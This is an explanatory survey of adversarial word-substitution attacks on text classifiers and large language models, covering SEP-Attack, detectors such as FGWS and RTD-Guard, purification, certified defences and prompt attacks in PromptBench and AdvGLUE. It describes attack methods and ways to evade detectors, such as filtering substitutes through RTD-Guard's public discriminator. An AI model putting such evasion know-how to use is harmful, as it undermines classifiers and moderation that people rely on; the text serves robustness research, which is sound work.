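A text that fools several different classifiers should be more likely to fool another. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, used a genetic algorithm to choose a group of models for this purpose, and turned the successful swaps into general replacement rules. SEP-Attack, published in 2026, also uses a group, but tailors the swaps to each text. To attack BERT, it uses four stand-ins: ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are relatives of BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. It scores a text X with the correct label y by

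δ(X) = Σ wₙ × [Mₙ(X, y) − the highest Mₙ(X, y′) for any wrong label y′],

where Mₙ is the probability from stand-in n and wₙ its weight. A stand-in that gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 contributes 0.4 times its weight for a positive review. The attack tries to make δ as low as possible:

1. Draw many random sets of weights and keep four that differ strongly from each other, since nobody knows which stand-in resembles the victim most.
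2. For each set, replace words in rough order of importance until 20% of the text has changed, then restore the least useful changes until only 15% remains. Repeat this ten times, which gives 40 texts in all.
3. Make a few further synonym swaps in each text and average δ over the results. A low average suggests that the text doesn't depend on one lucky combination of words.
4. Send the ten best texts to the victim. The attack succeeds if any of them fools it.

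The attacker thus needs no feedback while writing the texts, but gets ten tries. The two competing methods in the table also got ten tries. Success rates are for BERT, in per cent.

| Transfer attack | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on a group of models | 19.1 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 37.4 |
| Replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues | 38.0 | 22.4 | 42.7 | 25.9 |
| SEP-Attack | 70.2 | 58.8 | 93.0 | 99.1 |

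With ten tries, SEP-Attack did better than any of the attacks with 100 queries on the same data. Being allowed to change 15% of the words helps a great deal on long texts. It permits about 32 changes in an average IMDB review, where TextFooler made about 13. Some of the changes alter the reviewer's opinion. In one favourable review, "good performances" became "adequate performances" and an "engaging story" became an "implicate story".

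The special weights and the final selection contribute little. On AG News, the success rate was 57.3% with random weights and 58.4% without the selection step. The paper reports a larger gain on Yelp, but it compares these variants with 99.1%, the main result for IMDB. Compared with the 93.0% reported for Yelp, the selection step adds only 0.3 points. Repeatedly replacing and restoring words and having ten different texts to send probably matter more.

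The MR results also need caution. Liu and colleagues report 96.7% accuracy for BERT on unaltered MR sentences, about ten points above the usual figure, so the classifier's training data may have included the test sentences.

SEP-Attack still succeeded against commercial services, where the attacker doesn't know the model or its training data. On Yelp reviews, its success rate was 75.3% against Google's service and 64.1% against Alibaba's, while the best attack with 100 queries reached 37.1% against Google's and 59.8% against Alibaba's. Two of the query-based attacks in this test need scores, so these services evidently return more than a label. Much larger models also misclassified texts produced with the same stand-ins. The success rates against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were 65.0% and 64.4% on Yelp, and 38.7% and 32.3% on AG News.

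## Detecting and undoing word substitutions

Substitutes tend to be rarer in the victim classifier's training data than the words they replace, as Hauser and colleagues found for TextFooler. The wrong label also tends to be fragile, because most attacks stop at the first text that changes the label. That text is often just across the classifier's decision boundary, and its label may depend on only two or three words. Detectors flag texts that show one of these two signs. Purifiers rewrite every text before it is classified, to try to undo the effect of any substitutions. Other defences change how the classifier is trained.

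### Replacing rare words with common ones

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) compared how often replaced words and their substitutes occur in the training data, for attacks on RoBERTa. On IMDB, the words that PWWS replaced had an average log frequency of 6.9, or about 990 occurrences, while the substitutes averaged 4.4, or about 80 occurrences.

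Their detector, FGWS, tries to reverse such swaps:

1. Find the words in the text X that occur less often in the training data than a threshold δ.
2. For each one, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in ordinary word vectors, and pick the most frequent. Make the swap if this word is more common than the one in the text. Call the result X′.
3. Let y be the victim's label for X. Flag the text if the victim's confidence in y drops by more than a second threshold γ:

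P(y | X) − P(y | X′) > γ.

RoBERTa labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the label became negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS replaced both rare substitutes with the original words. Confidence in "negative" then fell to 0.1%, a drop of 0.562, so FGWS would flag the text even with a very conservative threshold γ.

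The repair can also cause errors. In a favourable DVD review that nobody had attacked, FGWS replaced the rare word "wholeheartedly" with "disagree". The review then read "i disagree recommend this dvd" and the label flipped to negative, so FGWS raised a false alarm. FGWS also missed an attack that changed "the same old killings" to "the same ancient killings", because "ancient" was too common to count as rare.

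The table shows results for RoBERTa in per cent.

| Data | Attack | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after FGWS | Attacks flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Genetic | 47.7 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 9.3 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 41.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 9.3 |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 40.8 | 61.7 | 57.0 | 11.4 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4 | 78.2 | 65.6 | 11.4 |

Running FGWS on unaltered texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

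The false alarms are a bigger problem in practice. Researchers usually test detectors on equal numbers of attacked and unaltered texts, but attacks are probably much rarer on a real website. If 100 out of 10,000 reviews were attacks, FGWS would flag 76 of them at the IMDB rates for PWWS. It would also flag about 920 unaltered reviews, so fewer than one alarm in twelve would be real. Even if a detector caught all 100 attacks, only about one alarm in ten would be real at this false-alarm rate.

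### Testing how much the answer depends on each word

A second approach removes words one at a time and records how the victim reacts. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, work with logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Let y* be the predicted label for the whole text. For each word w, they replace w with an "unknown" token and calculate

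WDR(w) = logit of y* − highest logit of any other label.

A negative margin means that hiding the word changes the prediction. One hostile review called a film "the worst trash I have ever seen" and "a sick joke". Hiding "worst" lowered the margin from 6.89 to 3.43, but the classifier still labelled the review negative, and hiding any other single word did not change the label either. An attack then changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier labelled the review positive with a margin of 4.02. Hiding "tough" lowered the margin to −3.64, and hiding "silly" lowered it to −2.75, so the wrong prediction depended on both substitutions.

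The detector sorts these values and passes the list to a small set of decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained the trees only on IMDB reviews, 1,500 unaltered and 1,500 attacked with PWWS, but the detector also detected other attacks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 94.2% for TextFooler and 88.0% for BAE. FGWS scored 86.0% and 65.6%.

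On the short sentences of MR, the method's score against PWWS attacks dropped to 74.1%, below the 78.9% for FGWS. The classifier's prediction for a short sentence often depends on one word even when the sentence is unaltered, so unaltered texts look suspicious too. The method also has to query the classifier once per word, which makes it slow on long texts.

### Measuring how unusual the features are

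A classifier converts each text into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer chooses a label from them. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, assume that the features z of ordinary texts in one class form a cloud with centre μ and covariance Σ, which describes how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The density at z is proportional to

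exp(−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

so it falls quickly as a text moves away from the centre, and fastest in directions where ordinary texts vary little. The detector flags texts with low density.

BERT produces 768 features, too many to estimate the cloud's shape reliably. Yoo, Jang and colleagues therefore reduce them to 100 and fit the cloud to the most compact half or so of the training texts, so that outliers don't distort it. Their method requires access to the victim's internal features but no examples of attacks.

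With the threshold set to allow 10% false alarms, the method caught 96.6% of TextFooler's attacks on BERT's IMDB classifier and 93.8% of BAE's. It again did much worse on short texts, catching 66.1% of TextFooler's attacks, 54.3% of PWWS's and 48.0% of BAE's on SST-2.

### RTD-Guard and words that look replaced

ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, learns from a task that closely resembles the detection of word substitutions. A small masked language model replaces some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell which words are original and which are replacements. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use this discriminator without any further training:

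1. The discriminator estimates, for every token, the probability that someone has replaced it.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the victim with the original text and the masked one, and squares the change in confidence in the original prediction.
4. It flags the text if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

One news item reported that a police force had warned about phishing after "its fraud squad chief was targeted". An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label switched from science and technology to world news with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked most of the altered phrase, the classifier predicted the correct label with 96% confidence. Its confidence in "world" therefore fell from 54% to at most 4%, a squared change of at least 0.25.

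The discriminator flags words that fit their context badly, while gradient methods select words that matter to the prediction. Masking the discriminator's choices is therefore less likely to change the prediction on an unaltered text. Masking the five most important words of a positive review could remove all its praise, whereas the five oddest words are often names or rare terms that have little to do with its sentiment.

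Zhu, Li and colleagues tested the detectors on BERT. The table gives the percentage of attacks each detector caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. TFAdjusted is the strict version of TextFooler.

| Data | Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | FGWS | 82.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| AG News | Feature density | 95.8 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 92.2 |
| AG News | Word-level logits | 96.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 94.1 |
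| AG News | RTD-Guard | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 100 |
| IMDB | FGWS | 84.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 72.6 |
| IMDB | Feature density | 96.6 | 88.2 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| IMDB | Word-level logits | 97.6 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| IMDB | RTD-Guard | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Yelp | FGWS | 84.7 | 88.9 | 62.4 | 79.7 |
| Yelp | Feature density | 95.8 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| Yelp | Word-level logits | 98.2 | 94.5 | 96.6 | 100 |
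| Yelp | RTD-Guard | 99.1 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 100 |

RTD-Guard was also the fastest. It processed 2,444 news items in 35.3 seconds, compared with 384.1 seconds for the word-level logit method.

Strict constraints on the attack hurt FGWS but not the other detectors. FGWS catches between 64% and 80% of TFAdjusted's texts. The other detectors are probably unaffected because an attack with very few substitutes to choose from rarely gets far past the point where the label changes, which makes its successes especially fragile. TFAdjusted succeeds so rarely that these percentages are based on a small and unusual group of texts. On SST-2, it produced only about 80 successes from 1,700 sentences, and Yoo, Jang and colleagues left it out of their tests on that dataset.

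RTD-Guard's results don't include SST-2, although the benchmark Zhu, Li and colleagues used contains it. Masking five tokens of a 17-word sentence removes much of its content, so we expect more false alarms on short texts.

### The AAAI 2026 detector

In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, presented at the AAAI conference, Tuck and Verma (2026) detect attacks by measuring how fragile the victim model's internal representation is, rather than its answer. Their detector uses the gradient to pick the 20 most important words, masks each one in turn, and measures how far the text's vector moves. The average movement was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. A BiLSTM then takes the movements and importance scores in word order and classifies the text as attacked or unaltered.

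On test sets with equal numbers of attacked and unaltered texts, GPS was 86% to 92% accurate against TextFooler and 76% to 87% accurate against BERT-Attack, so the paper's headline figure of over 85% does not hold for every test. In all four BERT-Attack tests on IMDB and Yelp, an older detector that measures how sharply the victim classifier's loss rises around a text did better than GPS.

GPS needs access to gradients and thousands of labelled attacks for training. It usually works on attacks it wasn't trained on, but when it was trained on attacks that misspell words, its F1 score against BERT-Attack was only 64.9%. Tuck and Verma didn't test it on TFAdjusted.

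### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of these results come from attacks that ignore the detector, but a real attacker might try to evade it. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to substitutes as common as the original words, which would defeat FGWS. This left the attacks with fewer candidates and made them much less successful.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues tested their detector more thoroughly, using an attacker that keeps swapping words after the label has changed. The extra swaps move the text closer to ordinary texts of the wrong class. They measured the chance that the detector rates a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random unaltered one. For TextFooler on IMDB, the extra swaps lowered this chance from 97.7% to 94.7% with BERT and from 98.6% to 92.9% with RoBERTa. It rose slightly for FGWS, presumably because the extra swaps introduced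 more rare words. A defender could therefore gain from running both detectors.

An attacker with full access to the victim can do more damage by searching directly for high-density texts. Such texts evaded the detector, but they contained more grammatical errors and resembled the originals less.

Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Zhu, Li and colleagues don't report any, and neither do Tuck and Verma. RTD-Guard looks particularly exposed because its discriminator is a public model. An attacker could download the discriminator and reject every substitute it flags. This would shrink the search space and probably lower the attack's success rate, but it is unclear by how much.

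### Undoing the changes without finding them first

Purifiers treat every text the same way, without first checking whether it is an attack. The Synonym Encoding Method uses a fixed table to replace each word with the code for its cluster of synonyms before the text reaches the classifier. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping them doesn't change the classifier's input. The clusters can't be too large, because the classifier can't distinguish words that share a code, and Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours connect "good" to "bad".

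*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) describes a method that makes 25 copies of a text and replaces 60% of the words in each with random synonyms, or 80% for film reviews. It leaves the most common words unchanged. The method then adds up the classifier's scores for the copies and outputs the label with the highest total. If that label differs from the classifier's label for the original text, the method also reports an attack.

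The method assumes that the attacker's substitutions depend on one another, so replacing some of them can undo the attack. Wang, Xiong and He tested this on news items that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network. When they replaced a random 40% of the words with an "unknown" token, the network classified about half of the altered items correctly, and still more than 90% of the unaltered ones. Synonyms worked better than the token because they preserve more of the meaning. Wang, Xiong and He also tested attacks aimed at the complete system, and report that it still did better than FGWS and an earlier detector.

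The replacements may not need to be synonyms. *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) draws random words from a vocabulary built for the dataset. This restored accuracy on attacked reviews to 83.7%, compared with 75.66% for random synonyms. A trained combination of both methods with FGWS reached 93.17%. However, restored accuracy can mislead when there are only two classes, because a program that reversed the classifier's answer would correct every successful attack but get most unaltered texts wrong.

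In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Song and Qiu (2022) use a masked language model to rewrite the text. They make several copies of the text, mask random words or insert extra masks, fill the masks with BERT, and average the classifier's probabilities over the copies. The same network fills the masks and classifies the text. They train it for both tasks, adding small gradient-based perturbations to the word vectors.

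They attacked the complete system, so the attacker saw the effect of the defence with every query. These are BERT's accuracies in per cent:

| Data | Attack | Substitutes per word | No defence | Purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 12 | 20.4 | 81.5 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 50 | 2.8 | 51.0 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 12 | 18.5 | 76.7 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 48 | 3.2 | 44.5 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12 | 32.8 | 61.5 |
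| AG News | TextFooler | 50 | 19.4 | 34.9 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 12 | 34.3 | 49.7 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 48 | 14.1 | 22.5 |

Accuracy on unaltered texts fell only slightly, from 94.1% to 93.0% on IMDB and from 92.0% to 90.6% on AG News. But the protection depends heavily on how many substitutes the attacker can try. When BERT-Attack could try its full set, the defended AG News classifier still got less than a quarter of its answers right.

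Some of the protection may come from randomness. The copies differ from one query to the next, so the scores fluctuate, and a greedy attack can choose a swap that scored well only by chance. An attacker could get more reliable scores by querying each text several times and averaging the results. The paper's figures for RoBERTa on AG News are unreliable because the row for the undefended model is identical to the one for IMDB.

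Later purifiers modify the same approach. *MaskPure* (2024) masks a random amount of text in each copy and combines the predictions by voting. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) uses a large language model to rewrite the text instead.

### Making a detector raise false alarms

An attacker may target the detector instead of the classifier. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) altered texts so that the classifier kept the correct label but the detector reported an attack. A moderator who sees many such alarms may stop trusting the detector or switch it off. Rusert tested FGWS, UAPAD (which checks whether a fixed disturbance changes the classifier's answer) and the word-level logit method. The detectors' accuracy, averaged over the classifiers for each dataset, fell by 20 to 71 points, with FGWS losing the most. Short texts were the most vulnerable.

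These alarms correctly flag text that somebody has tampered with, and are false only in the sense that the classifier hasn't been fooled. Three annotators who saw the text and both programs' answers sided with the detector for 41% of these texts, compared with 67% of texts altered by PWWS.

Rusert's partial remedy is to ignore an alarm when the classifier is very confident, because ordinary attacks usually leave its confidence low. On AG News, this raised FGWS's accuracy on the misleading texts from 34.9% to 82.6% but lowered the share of PWWS attacks it caught from 96.8% to 88.9%. The remedy would help less against an attacker who keeps swapping words until the classifier is confident in the wrong label.

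### Whether training on altered texts helps

Adversarial training adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Researchers disagree about how well it works. Alzantot et al. and Morris et al. found no clear benefit, while Jin et al. found a small one, with BERT's accuracy on MR rising from 11.5% to 18.7%. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* reports that training with A2T made classifiers more robust to both A2T and other attacks.

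Part of the disagreement probably comes from when the altered texts are made. The first three groups made them once, against a finished model, and then retrained it. The retrained model has new weak points that a new attack can search for. A2T takes little enough computation to run again throughout training, so each round targets the model's current weaknesses. The training step in the defence by Hauser and colleagues, which also makes new alterations for each batch, helped a great deal on its own.

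The same defence can also look useful or nearly useless depending on how many substitutes per word the attacker is allowed in the test. Li, Song and Qiu trained BERT on word swaps chosen by gradient. When TextFooler had 12 substitutes per word, the training raised BERT's accuracy under attack on IMDB from 20.4% to 36.1%. With 50 substitutes, it raised accuracy only from 2.8% to 8.0%.

Some training methods protect better but reduce accuracy on unaltered text. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* proposes ASCC, a defence that trains on the most damaging mixture of each word's synonym vectors. In tests by Li, Song and Qiu, ASCC kept 71.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 45.0% for ordinary BERT. However, its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 77.0%, compared with 94.0% for ordinary BERT.

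### What certified methods guarantee

All the results so far depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certified method instead proves, for a particular text, that no permitted combination of swaps can change the classifier's answer. Jia and colleagues do this with interval bounds. For each word, they draw a box around its vector and those of all its permitted substitutes, then calculate the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, the text is safe from these swaps.

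With the earlier vectors for "good" (1.0, 1.0), "decent" (1.6, 1.1) and "fine" (1.1, 0.8), a classifier might output "positive" whenever 3 − 2a + b is above zero, where a and b are the coordinates. The box runs from 1.0 to 1.6 in a and from 0.8 to 1.1 in b. The lowest score in it is 3 − 3.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so neither substitute can change the output. This bound is conservative, because no word has the vector (1.6, 0.8) and the lowest-scoring substitute, "decent", scores 0.9. In a deep network, the extra width accumulates from layer to layer, and the bounds can become too wide to prove anything.

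Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the bounds narrow. The resulting models were 75% accurate under attack on both IMDB and SNLI. On IMDB, models trained the ordinary way were 8% accurate under attack, and models trained on randomly altered texts were 35% accurate.

*SAFER*, by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), needs only the network's outputs, so it also works with BERT. It classifies many copies of a text, each with words randomly replaced by synonyms, and takes the most common answer, much like the purifier of Wang, Xiong and He. The proof uses the fact that many of the possible random copies stay the same after an attacker swaps a few words. Suppose that 85% of the copies of a review are classified as positive and 15% as negative, and that the permitted swaps can shift either share by at most 30 points. The positive share is then still at least 55% and the negative share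 at most 45%, so the answer stays positive. Because the method estimates the shares from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Both guarantees cover only the substitutes on the defender's list. An attacker who draws on a masked language model can use words outside that list. The guarantees can also be harmful if the list contains bad synonyms, because the classifier must then give the same answer even when a swap reverses the meaning.

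RanMASK, by Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2021), needs no synonym list and instead assumes a limit on the number of changed words. It makes many copies of the text, hides most of the words in each at random, and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. If it hides 90% of the words, five altered words are all hidden in about 59% of the copies, whatever the attacker chose. Zeng, Xu and colleagues could certify more than half of the AG News items against any change of five words, but attacks on long reviews often change more than that. When Li, Song and Qiu ran TextFooler on IMDB with 50 substitutes per word, RoBERTa with RanMASK kept 23.7% accuracy, slightly less than the 25.2% it kept without any defence.

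## Word substitution against prompts and large language models

Most of the victim models so far were trained for a single task on thousands of labelled examples. A large language model such as GPT-4 can classify texts without that training if the user describes the task. Its input then has two parts, the instruction P and the text x, and an attacker can replace words in either.

An attack on the text still searches for an altered text x′ that changes the model's answer. An attack on the instruction searches for an altered instruction P′ that lowers the model's accuracy on a whole dataset, so one altered instruction can cause thousands of errors. Outsiders can usually write only the text, because the system's owner writes the instruction. Tests of altered instructions are therefore more useful for measuring how much the owner's wording matters than for studying attackers.

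Success is also harder to measure. Many commercial services return only the model's text, so the attacker has label-only access. That text may not contain a label, and a scoring program will normally count such an answer as wrong. Accuracy also varies between instructions even without an attack. Attacks on instructions require especially many queries, because the attacker has to run many texts through the model to test a single change.

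### TextFooler and BERT-Attack on instructions

In *PromptBench*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted seven existing attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack, to instructions. Some instructions described the task, while others gave the model a role, such as a sentiment analysis tool. Both types came with and without three worked examples. The researchers wrote ten instructions of each type and attacked the three with the highest accuracy.

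Finding one adversarial instruction took an average of 100 passes through the dataset. For the 872 sentences of SST-2, this took about 87,000 queries. For ChatGPT, Zhu and colleagues used samples of at most 200 texts, which still required up to 20,000 queries per instruction.

An attack must not replace the label names, because the prompt would then no longer specify which answers the model should give. PromptBench therefore keeps a list of protected words and lets attacks change only the other words in the instruction. In a sentiment example in PromptBench's *Prompt Attack* documentation, the list contains "positive", "negative" and "content", which presumably marks where the text goes. One attack replaced "choose" with "pause", so the instruction read "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'".

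The measure of success is the performance drop rate:

1 − (accuracy with the altered instruction / accuracy with the original instruction).

The calculation is the same as for the attack success rate, but here one wording has to work for the whole dataset.

The table gives the average drop rates, in per cent, for the eight classification datasets that Zhu and colleagues used. For the last column, they reworded the instructions through translation. GPT-4 wrote versions of each instruction in six languages, and Google's translation service translated them back into English.

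| Data | Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 36 | 33 | 28 |
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 45 | 46 | 27 |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | 28 | 31 | 30 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 29 | 37 | 28 |
| MNLI | Entailment, three labels | 30 | 38 | 11 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 54 | 56 | 35 |
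| RTE | Entailment, two labels | 28 | 31 | 28 |
| WNLI | Entailment, two labels | 31 | 32 | 36 |

Across all 13 datasets, which include translation and mathematics, TextFooler averaged 33% and BERT-Attack averaged 35%. The two attacks that introduce typing errors averaged 20% and 23%. Two others, which add irrelevant text to the end of the instruction, averaged 13% and 16%.

### How much of the drop comes from ordinary rewording

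The translated instructions are the closest thing in PromptBench to a control, because their wording comes from translation, not a search for damaging words. They lowered accuracy by an average of 28% over the eight classification datasets, compared with 35% for TextFooler and 38% for BERT-Attack. The search for damaging words made little or no difference on QQP, RTE and WNLI, but a much larger one on MNLI, CoLA and QNLI. If the translation figures come from the worst of several versions, an ordinary rewording would lower accuracy by less, though probably still by a large amount.

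The way the instructions were chosen also exaggerates every figure in the table. Zhu and colleagues attacked the best three of ten instructions. Some of these probably did well partly by luck, so almost any change would tend to lower their accuracy. Two unaltered instructions of the same type could differ by nearly 15 points on the same dataset and model.

Some alterations also changed the meaning of the instructions. For a mathematics task, TextFooler changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address". Five volunteers compared original and altered instructions. In one version of the paper, they judged that 44% of TextFooler's changes, 55% of BERT-Attack's and 94% of the translations preserved the meaning. The latest version, retitled *PromptRobust*, reports an average of over 85% across attacks, after the researchers tuned the word-level attacks to produce better synonyms. Excluding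 the instructions that the volunteers rejected lowered the average drop only slightly, to 29% for TextFooler and 31% for BERT-Attack.

### Differences between models

UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model from Google, and GPT-4 were the most robust. Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT, was the least robust. PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* lists an average drop on SST-2 of 4% for T5-Large, a small Google model, and 83% for Vicuna. But Vicuna's accuracy on SST-2 averaged only 21% even with unaltered instructions. Random guessing would give 50%, so many of its answers can't have been usable labels. Much of its drop may therefore come from answers in the wrong form rather than from misjudged reviews.

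GPT-4's good result is also uncertain, because it was tested only on instructions that the attacks had altered to mislead ChatGPT. Altered instructions transferred poorly between the other models. BERT-Attack's instructions for T5-Large lowered ChatGPT's performance by an average of 18%, and those for ChatGPT lowered T5-Large's by 5%. Some transferred instructions improved the second model's performance.

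The PromptBench leaderboard covers T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, UL2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. All six date from 2023 or earlier, so the benchmark's results are mainly of historical interest.

### Texts made against BERT and given to GPT-4

Attacking a large language model directly takes many queries, so some researchers use texts that already fooled smaller models. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of such texts called AdvGLUE. The team ran 14 kinds of attack on sentences from five standard datasets, using BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models as victim models. They kept a text only if it also fooled the other two victims, and dropped word-level attacks that had changed more than 15% of the words.

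Human annotators then checked the remaining texts. At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated texts. Wang and colleagues concluded that most attacks tend to produce invalid or ambiguous texts. The filtering makes AdvGLUE a much fairer test than raw attack output, but most of it isn't synonym substitution. Of its 4,978 test texts, 1,251 come from TextFooler, BERT-Attack or the particle-swarm attack. The others contain typing errors, mixtures of several kinds of change, rewritten or added sentences, and examples written by people.

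ELECTRA's average score fell from 93.16 on the ordinary datasets to 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Zhu and colleagues later gave AdvGLUE texts to GPT-4 and combined them with altered instructions. These are its accuracies in per cent:

| Instruction | Texts | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 96.1 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 64.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| Original | AdvGLUE | 63.5 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 74.1 | 66.9 |
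| TextFooler | AdvGLUE | 2.0 | 1.3 | 46.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| BERT-Attack | AdvGLUE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 71.6 | 24.6 |
| Translation | AdvGLUE | 0.0 | 38.5 | 48.8 | 65.5 | 42.0 | 39.0 |

With the original instruction, GPT-4 lost about 15 points on average, far fewer than ELECTRA. This gap doesn't prove that GPT-4 was harder to attack, because Wang and colleagues had selected texts that fool BERT and its relatives, which ELECTRA resembles much more than GPT-4 does.

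The scores near zero, however, probably arose because the altered instruction led GPT-4 to give answers that the scoring program couldn't read as "positive" or "negative". SST-2 has only two labels, so a model that answered at random would get about half of them right. To score 0% with readable answers, GPT-4 would have to recognise the sentiment of every sentence and then name the opposite label. The translated instruction also led to a score of 0% on SST-2, so this can happen without any search for damaging words. These results are also hard to reconcile with GPT-4's place among the most robust models in the main test.

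*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also used AdvGLUE, with several instructions, and added AdvGLUE++, a new collection made with word-level attacks on three open language models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. On the texts made against Alpaca, GPT-4 averaged 55.6% accuracy, 32 points below its accuracy on unaltered texts. That drop is about twice the one Zhu and colleagues measured on AdvGLUE. The instructions differed, but the drop may be larger because texts made against a language model transfer better to GPT-4 than texts made against BERT. Some of the drop may also come from texts whose correct label had changed, a frequent problem in Wang and colleagues' texts before filtering.

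Instructions often include worked examples, which an attacker could also alter. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) tests adversarial content in the task description, the question or the examples. It compares successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o because an old attack can become more or less effective when a provider replaces the model behind a service.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A fixed set of texts can't be used to measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to the model. The label-only attack in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) does adapt. It has no access to class probabilities, so it prompts the model to state its confidence instead. The first prompt is for several guesses at the label, 20 for film reviews and news. The second is for the model's confidence in each guess, on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest".

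The attack turns these answers into a probability for each label. In simplified form, every label starts with 1 point, and each guess adds between 1 and 5 points to its label, depending on the stated confidence. A label's probability is its share of all the points.

Suppose the model makes three guesses about a review: positive with high confidence (4 points), positive with medium confidence (3) and negative with low confidence (2). Each label also starts with 1 point, so "positive" has 8 of the 11 points, or 73%. After a swap, the guesses are the same, but the confidence is medium, low and medium. "Positive" now has 6 of 10 points, or 60%. The label hasn't changed, but the attack keeps the swap because it lowered the share for "positive", then goes on to the next word.

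The rest is a simple greedy attack. It picks up to five words in random order, tries their neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. The next table gives success rates (%) against two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. SSPAttack, like TextHoaxer, uses only predicted labels and starts from a heavily altered text.

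| Model | Data | Accuracy before attack | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | SST-2 | 90.6 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3 | AG News | 61.6 | 19.4 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 | StrategyQA | 60.2 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 45.7 |
| Mistral | SST-2 | 87.9 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| Mistral | AG News | 66.0 | 26.4 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| Mistral | StrategyQA | 59.9 | 26.2 | 31.0 | 39.3 |

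The confidence attack did best in every row, and its successes on SST-2 and AG News took an average of only 25 to 43 queries. Ranking the words by deletion first raised its success rate against Llama 3 on SST-2 from 19.7% to 28.3% but required about ten more queries.

The high success rates on StrategyQA are the least convincing. A model that knew the answers to 20% of the questions and guessed the rest would be right 60% of the time, about as often as Llama 3 was. Two thirds of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, which a small change of wording could easily flip. The attack's 45.7% success rate could come entirely from questions that the model couldn't answer.

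Some of the swaps also change the opinion a review expresses. The attack changed one review's description of a film from "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama 3 then labelled the review negative. The new label isn't clearly wrong, because "refreshingly" is praise and "blithely" is closer to criticism.

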